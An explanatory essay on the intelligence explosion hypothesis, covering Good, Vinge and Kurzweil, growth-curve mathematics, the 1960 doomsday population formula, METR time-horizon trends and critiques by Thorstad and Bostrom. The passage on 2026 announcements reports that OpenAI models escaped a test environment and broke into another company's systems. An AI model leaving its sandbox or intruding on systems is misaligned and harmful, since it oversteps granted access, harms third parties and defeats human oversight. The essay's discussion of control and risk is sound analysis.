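# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and its critics in economics and humanist ethics

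## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that machines able to improve machines will set off a sustained, accelerating rise in machine capability, to far above the human level. In the process behind it, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. Many people call the result the technological singularity, a looser term for the point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or follow. Authors differ on what would cause it.

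Some versions stop there, but the best-known one adds that people will merge with the machines and that life afterwards will be far better. Economists and humanist ethicists object to large but different parts of this version.

### Good's argument

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Eight years later, the British statistician I. J. Good described a more specific mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM. People build a good enough machine and put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good (1962) then sketched how the builders might get that far. They would start with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby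 Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

The version that everyone quotes came from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
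3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. The fourth step, Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, holds only if the gains do not shrink too fast. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates this step as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, but such a chain can continue forever and still produce a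 limited total gain. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20.

Good also assumed that the gap between ordinary and superhuman ability is small. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

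Good was less sure that this would be welcome. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but warned that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, but no one did. The missed date counts against his estimate of how hard the machine would be to build. It doesn't weaken the five steps of his argument, which claims only that an explosion would follow if such a machine were built.

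### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He took the word from a remark by John von Neumann, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958, about progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge read von Neumann as referring to the acceleration of ordinary technology, but he himself put the emphasis on the creation of minds greater than human ones. In his view, "our models must be discarded" past that point, and people living before it have no good way to predict what comes after.

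He argued by analogy that progress would be fast. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they run trials in their heads instead of in the world, one generation at a time. Machines that ran those trials even faster would, he thought, open a comparable gap between themselves and us, and would create still more intelligent successors in even less time.

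Vinge also broadened the possible routes to superhuman intelligence to four: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and based on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs fast ("weak superhumanity") from one that is different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. The distinction matters for the whole debate because faster chips provide speed, but it is not obvious what would produce a different kind of mind.

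Vinge thought competition made the singularity nearly unavoidable if it was possible at all, since any government that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He was also more pessimistic than Good about control, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil argued from history that technologies help to build their successors, so progress is exponential or faster. In his account, a technology also attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself increase. When one method reached its limits, he expected another to replace it. He therefore forecast about 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate.

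In Kurzweil's account, self-improvement comes late, as the continuation of a very old trend. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would find ways to become more intelligent still. These scientists are enhanced people or their descendants, which is his biggest departure from Good. He includes "this merger of man and machine" in his description of the singularity. He is also the optimist of the three, and expects the new intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to people who stay biological.

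In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account of his forecasts, he expects our effective intelligence to increase a billionfold by 2045.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and elasticity

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, though writers on this subject use "exponential" for any alarming increase. Kurzweil illustrates constant percentage growth with the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The number of grains rises by 100 per cent with each square. Halfway across the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, and at the end about 18 million trillion. However large the numbers get,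 an exponential curve does not reach infinity on any date.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time, and its percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. For example, a quantity whose size after *t* years is 20/(20 − *t*) starts at 1, growing at 5 per cent a year. It reaches 2 after ten years, when it is growing at 10 per cent a year, then 4 after fifteen years and 8 after seventeen and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end, so in practice a hyperbolic forecast means very fast growth until the curve no longer holds.

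*Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name of the singularity to this kind of mathematical breakdown. Kurzweil, however, says that growth rates in his version "remain finite", however large, and that there only appears to be a break because unenhanced people cannot follow what is happening. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he described ever smarter minds arriving at ever shorter intervals, which looks more like hyperbolic growth. Good's five steps do not specify a growth curve.

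The curve that self-improvement would follow depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Economists measure such relationships with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If 1 per cent more researchers yield 0.5 per cent more useful ideas a year, the elasticity of ideas with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5, a laboratory would have to quadruple its research staff to double its yearly output of ideas. The same measure applies when the researchers are machines.

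### Four claims that travel together

The popular forecast, which is mostly Kurzweil's, contains four claims:

- Past technological progress has been accelerating.
- Machine self-improvement will run away.
- People will merge with machines.
- The result will be good.

Any of these could be true while the others were false. Vinge described a world in which past acceleration is real but no runaway follows. Hardware improves for decades, then levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work. Engineers are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought that people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. So a good result does not require a runaway or a merger, or even past acceleration, since slow, steady progress might leave people just as well off, only later.

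Good's five steps do not assume that change has been accelerating. One ultraintelligent machine would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, even after a century of stagnation. The steps also do not involve people merging with machines.

People could merge with computers in an otherwise ordinary world. The near-term projects on Vinge's list were links between nerves and silicon for artificial limbs, and a 100-bit-per-second brain connection, which would be enough to help stroke patients. Neither requires machines that redesign themselves. People might continue from there until they were thoroughly wired to their computers, while the computers improved only slowly, and they might regret it.

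The first theorists of an intelligence explosion insisted that it could end badly. In a passage of the 1959 lecture that Stafforini reproduces, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, but not the most frightening possibility. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat the likelihood of an explosion and its consequences as separate questions, which seems right.

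The claims lend each other some support. A long record of acceleration makes a runaway somewhat easier to believe in. Kurzweil expects a good outcome largely because of the merger, since there is less reason to fear a new intelligence that grows out of human civilisation and continues to represent it. Someone who doubts the merger needs another reason for optimism.

### The announcements of 2026

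In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity was close or had already come. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of standing in its "foothills", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Elon Musk said it had arrived, in a post that The Week dates to a few weeks before Sam Altman's remarks in July. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* puts a similar declaration by Musk in January, so he may well have said it more than once. Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the story on 27 July, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face.

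Altman's singularity is mild by the standards of the older literature. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes that he expects gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding. It cautions that he was not announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) or a system that can improve itself endlessly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that as far as he knew none of these men had defined the term, and he tried several definitions himself. One was that technology is beyond human control, but he wrote that people can still switch the systems off and that a human at OpenAI had launched the Hugging Face test without the usual safeguards. Kurzweil's definition requires people to have merged with AI, which Marcus said had clearly not happened.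 Another, drawn from Good, requires a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. Of ten tasks that Marcus thought an AI as good as the best humans should manage, he counted at most two that current systems could do. He thought Hassabis's word "foothills" was safer.

The complaint about definitions seems right and damaging, because nobody can check the announcements without a definition. The tally of two in ten is weaker evidence, since it is Marcus's own count and may be out of date. Later in the year, the newsletter Telling the Future could cite OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May. The code figure is relevant to Good's mechanism because it concerns machines helping to build machines, but it does not show whether each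 round of help is larger than the last.

### Who disputes what

Economists mostly question whether self-improvement would keep speeding up, whether better AI would bring explosive economic growth, and whether abundance would follow, with machines supplying most goods and services at very low cost. Explosive growth here means world output rising by about 30 per cent a year or more, against about 3 per cent now. Some economists also doubt that past progress has accelerated as Kurzweil describes. Humanist ethicists, who judge a technology by what it does to human life and character, mostly dispute the claims that people could merge with machines and remain themselves, that human judgement is a kind of calculation which a machine could take over, and that more intelligence would serve what people value.

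## Extrapolating accelerating returns

Past acceleration is the easiest claim in the popular forecast to check, because much of the data already exists. Judging how far a curve that fits the data can justifiably be extended is harder. Forecasters have extended such curves for computing, population, economic output and, most recently, AI.

### Kurzweil's computing record

The best evidence for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the falling price of computing. In his 2001 essay, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His line curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, where growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight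 line.

These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling off as the technology neared its limits. Each time, a new technology took over and growth continued. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was therefore only the fifth stage of a longer trend. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional chips taking over. The four transitions are decent evidence that growth in computing can continue beyond the limits of any one technology, but they all come from a single industry.

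He explains the upward bend with a model in which better computers add to the knowledge of how to build computers, and more knowledge makes computers better. That loop alone produces ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, he adds the assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially. The acceleration in his model therefore comes from growing spending, which cannot outpace the whole economy forever. If spending levelled off, the model would go back to growth at a constant percentage rate.

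The dates 2029 and 2045 rest partly on this curve. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains around 2049. If he underestimated the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand, annual doubling would make up the difference in only about ten years.

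However, Kurzweil wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. The 2029 date allows extra time for software, which he hoped to get largely by copying the brain's design, with robots the size of blood cells scanning it from inside. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. This estimate treats calculations per second as a measure of intelligence, which the price series does not justify.

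### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2000 rate, comes from his claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460 years. Kurzweil does not print this sum, but the same method reproduces another of his figures, a century of progress in the first 25 years (20, plus 40, plus half of 80).

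This way of counting gives a high total. The total is about 14,800 years if the rate rises smoothly, and 10,230 if each decade stays at its starting rate. The doubling time affects the total far more. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, smooth growth gives only about 900 years of progress in the century.

*How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, applied Kurzweil's claim to the past. A doubling every ten years, or growth of about 7 per cent a year, implies that people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post concludes that this cannot be right on any reasonable definition of progress. A defender could answer that Kurzweil was measuring how quickly new methods replace old ones, not knowledge or well-being, but then it is unclear what a "year of progress" measures.

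The lack of a unit also makes mistakes hard to notice. The published summary of Kurzweil's 2005 talk *Kurzweil's Law* predicts changes in the next 90 years equivalent to those of the last 10,000 years. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the next 90 years do bring about 10,000 years of progress at today's rate. But by the same rule, past progress was so slow that the last 10,000 years amount to less than two decades of progress at today's rate. Matching them should therefore take about ten years, not 90.

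### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off, but this is usually invisible in the early data. The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two S-curves that grow at almost the same rate at first but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
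|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After six years, the lower S-curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential, a gap that few historical series are accurate enough to reveal. After ten years, it is at half the exponential's value. The percentage by which this kind of curve falls short of the exponential is roughly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. When the shortfall is 1 per cent, which nobody would notice, the curve still has a hundredfold increase to come.

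Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves for forecasting, argues against Kurzweil that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. World population and American oil production both looked exponential before they slowed. Modis expects an S-curve to grow only about another hundredfold from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to take off. That would rule out endless growth, but a hundredfold increase in machines' abilities might still leave people far behind.

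Modis also objects to Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones, which run from the first cells to modern inventions and show ever shorter gaps between events. Whoever picks the milestones largely decides the result. An author who chooses one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and so on down to ten will find a perfect acceleration that culminates today. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have found one that culminated in 1900. Kurzweil responded in *The Singularity Is Near* by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which all show acceleration. But the people who drew up those lists were nearly all modern, so they probably shared a tendency to remember recent events in more detail. Modis's argument seems stronger. The price of computing is much better evidence of acceleration than lists of milestones, since measuring it doesn't require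 anyone to judge how important each calculation is.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen accepted the hardware trend but doubted that software would keep up. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more complicated it turns out to be, so each further step takes more work. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain may be growing exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

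Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that smooth trends can emerge from unpredictable projects, just as a gas follows simple laws even though its molecules move at random. He also argued that the brain's basic design cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome contains too little information to specify such a design and the brain repeats the same patterns many times.

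AI has not developed the way either Allen or Kurzweil expected. Language models learned mostly from enormous amounts of text. Their developers did not need the deep theory of human thought that Allen considered essential, or Kurzweil's detailed brain scans. Allen's "complexity brake" may still apply to AI research itself, if each advance takes more effort than the last.

### The population formula of 1960

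The best-known failure of a curve that reached infinity concerns people. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science* in 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three authors argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming its environment. Growth per head should then rise with the number of heads. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with the following result:

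*population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99*

The formula divides by zero at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. Its exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola, so the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining until that date halves. The date had a stated margin of error of five and a half years, so the exact day was never meant seriously. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

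The next table compares the formula's values with the actual population. The population figures up to 2020 come from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, and the projection for July 2026 comes from Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual or projected (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.04 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.28 |
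| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.08 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.30 |

For thirty years, the forecast looked too low. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. By 2000 the formula's figure was 13 per cent too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

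The falling growth rate was a much earlier sign that the formula would fail. According to Our World in Data, population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 per cent. Under the formula, it would have kept rising, from about 1.5 per cent in 1963 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The population grew by 22 per cent in the 1960s, compared with 17 per cent under the formula, and by 18.5 per cent in the 1980s, compared with 27 per cent.

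Growth had therefore fallen behind the formula by about 1980, but the lead from earlier decades hid this until the 1990s. This may explain why writers disagree about when the forecast failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence to the late 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates it to around 1993.

The forecast failed because the feedback depended on people's willingness to have children. A larger population could still produce better technology, which could produce more food, but people chose smaller families as they became richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that smaller families would break the curve, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half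 its 1960 level. Growth slowed without a worldwide control mechanism and without the population running out of food or space.

There was also a mathematical reason for caution. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback is weak. But the feedback becomes strong as the population approaches the predicted infinity, so the approximation fails near the date that made the formula famous.

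The formula's long record of success was also weaker than it looked. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed in 1960 that Elizabeth I of England could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the fast hyperbola, which now reaches infinity in 2030, began only around 1700. The earlier data follow a slower curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130, so on this fit Elizabeth would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have predicted from population data in 1600.

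Yakovenko himself forecasts that the world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The Statistics Times projection for 2026 is already higher than that, although the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used are slightly lower. Our World in Data gives a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.4 billion in 2086.

### Fits to the whole of economic history

Economists have found similar acceleration over much longer periods. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) used population estimates going back to one million BCE. Kremer assumed that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population has more ideas for everyone to share. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas. The model predicts that the population growth rate will rise in proportion to population, and it roughly did for most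 of history.

Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, the largest of these regions, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the mechanism as well as the curve. However, Kremer's work does not imply a date when growth becomes infinite, because in his model population growth can fall once people are rich enough.

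In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) fitted about two million years of world output with separate periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. If the pattern repeats, the economy could enter a new period within a century and start doubling in days. Hanson said the data only weakly suggest this, which is fair because there have been only two transitions between periods.

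In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a single accelerating curve that allows for random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would happen and took the infinity as a sign that some part of the model must eventually stop holding. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than the model predicts.

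Roodman's 2047 and Kurzweil's 2045 come from quite different data, so the first date does little to confirm the second. Much of the shape of Roodman's curve comes from centuries in which extra output supported a larger population, a link that has since broken. More usefully, Kremer's mechanism explains why growth used to accelerate and why it stopped accelerating. If machines could do research, extra output could again lead to more researchers, without requiring more people. We cannot tell from the historical curve how strong this new feedback loop would be.

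### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and on that basis claimed a success rate of 86 per cent.

Other people have graded Kurzweil less generously. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, asked volunteers to grade the same forecasts, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers marked more than half as plainly false. Some of the gap probably comes from judgement calls, such as whether a prediction that everyone would use a device counts as true when only a few people own one. But Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a lenient reading, so the volunteers'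 grades deserve more weight.

Kurzweil mostly erred by predicting that technologies would arrive sooner or spread faster than they did. In the 2001 essay, he expected computers to read on their own and understand what they read by the second decade of this century, which now looks like a good forecast that was a few years early. His 2029 date for human-level AI seemed eccentric for most of the time since he proposed it, but many forecasters now give similar dates.

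### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has produced the closest thing AI has to Kurzweil's price series. Its researchers measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. They then find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, its "50 per cent time horizon". *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary tests soon become too easy and scores on different tests are not comparable, but human working time provides a common scale. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about 50 minutes.

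METR's first study found a doubling time of about seven months. On that trend, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. The article warns against reading this as a forecast that AI will replace most workers. The tasks tested are mainly in software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. On METR's messiness scale, which goes up to 16, its two harder sets of tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. These limits are a good reason not to equate a one-month horizon with a month of ordinary work, but they do not show that the trend will slow.

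The trend sped up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with more than six months for the whole series since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in this version was 60 minutes, so doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of under four hours by March 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, so even people who trusted the original trend were too cautious.

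Sixteen hours is also about the limit of what the test can measure. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes higher values as unreliable with its current tasks. This is a serious limitation because, in the case of the population forecast, growth slowed while the total was still ahead of schedule. A similar slowdown in AI could be hard to see until METR has longer tasks.

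There are some hints of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies made quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that they cannot keep multiplying this spending once it makes up a large share of the total. One commenter on the post pointed out that the series for 80 per cent success already seemed to be back on its older, slower slope. Another noted that some of METR's own staff suspected measurement noise in the latest 50 per cent figures. However, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent series, still much shorter than seven months.

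If the 16-hour estimate is about right, a horizon of one working month is a little over three doublings away. AI systems would reach it in early 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in early 2028 at the old rate of every seven months. Uncertainty about the trend therefore shifts the date by only about a year. Whether AI systems do as well on messy work as on METR's tasks matters much more.

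Expert forecasts vary far more. In four polls that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely that the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

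*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. In July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

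Different definitions explain part of the spread. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. But in a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to shift the later dates earlier, though it is hard to say by how much, since AI systems have often passed tests long before they could do the jobs those tests were supposed to represent.

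## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

World population stopped growing hyperbolically because people chose smaller families. A loop in which machines design machines wouldn't depend on that choice, but it could weaken for other reasons. Whether it accelerates or fades depends on how much better a machine becomes at designing machines as it gets more intelligent.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

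Chalmers divides the route to an intelligence explosion into three stages. First, people build AI as intelligent as an average human. This soon leads to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. For the last stage he relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent better than its designers can build a successor that is 10 per cent better again, and so on, the gains compound.

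Chalmers listed several ways the premise could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or it may have little to do with design ability. Returns may also diminish from one generation to the next, which could keep the total gain small however long the process continued.

Even if the premise holds, it does not specify how long each generation takes. At 10 per cent per generation, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations, or 73 years if each takes a year. The dramatic versions therefore add what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In this scenario, computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed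 would be infinite.

Chalmers does not think physics allows this. He argues that the human brain is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so self-improvement could reach those limits and still produce machines far more intelligent than people.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

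Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing helped invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and one success at the start of a field cannot show that the fiftieth round of self-improvement will produce as large a gain as the first.

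Thorstad also has broader reasons to expect growth to fade. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. A single slow step can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs only ten times faster. Factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are already not much larger than atoms. He also argues that it is an extraordinary claim that growth will continue until machines exceed us by several orders of magnitude, so it needs extraordinary evidence.

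He requires a lot of growth, and some of his readers thought it was too much. In the discussion below *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, one asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. The reply was that acceleration that soon stops produces something like the population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but did not make history impossible to understand. This is a fair reply to people who predict godlike machines, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether AI could improve a hundredfold in a year.

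### Bostrom's argument from optimisation power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a system's rate of improvement as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

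Bostrom assumes that once a machine does its own design work, its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence, stays constant, the result is ordinary exponential growth. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

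Bostrom suggested several reasons why recalcitrance might be so low, including that engineers could quickly tidy up the first computer emulation of a human brain, and that a system could absorb the whole Library of Congress and move to faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely, but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad replies that this only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

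The main historical evidence is Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months while the effort applied to it stayed roughly constant. If so, recalcitrance must have fallen as his argument requires, since the same effort produced ever larger gains. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant and that transistors are not intelligence. He cites research that found the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

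That conclusion does not follow for hardware, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per *unit*, and the eighteen-fold increase is in the effort per *doubling*. A doubling added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. Bostrom was wrong about constant effort, but if transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three-millionfold over the period, so the effort per extra transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other objection, that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence.

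His evidence is that in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. He points out that if machines had gained intelligence in proportion to their number of transistors, they would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

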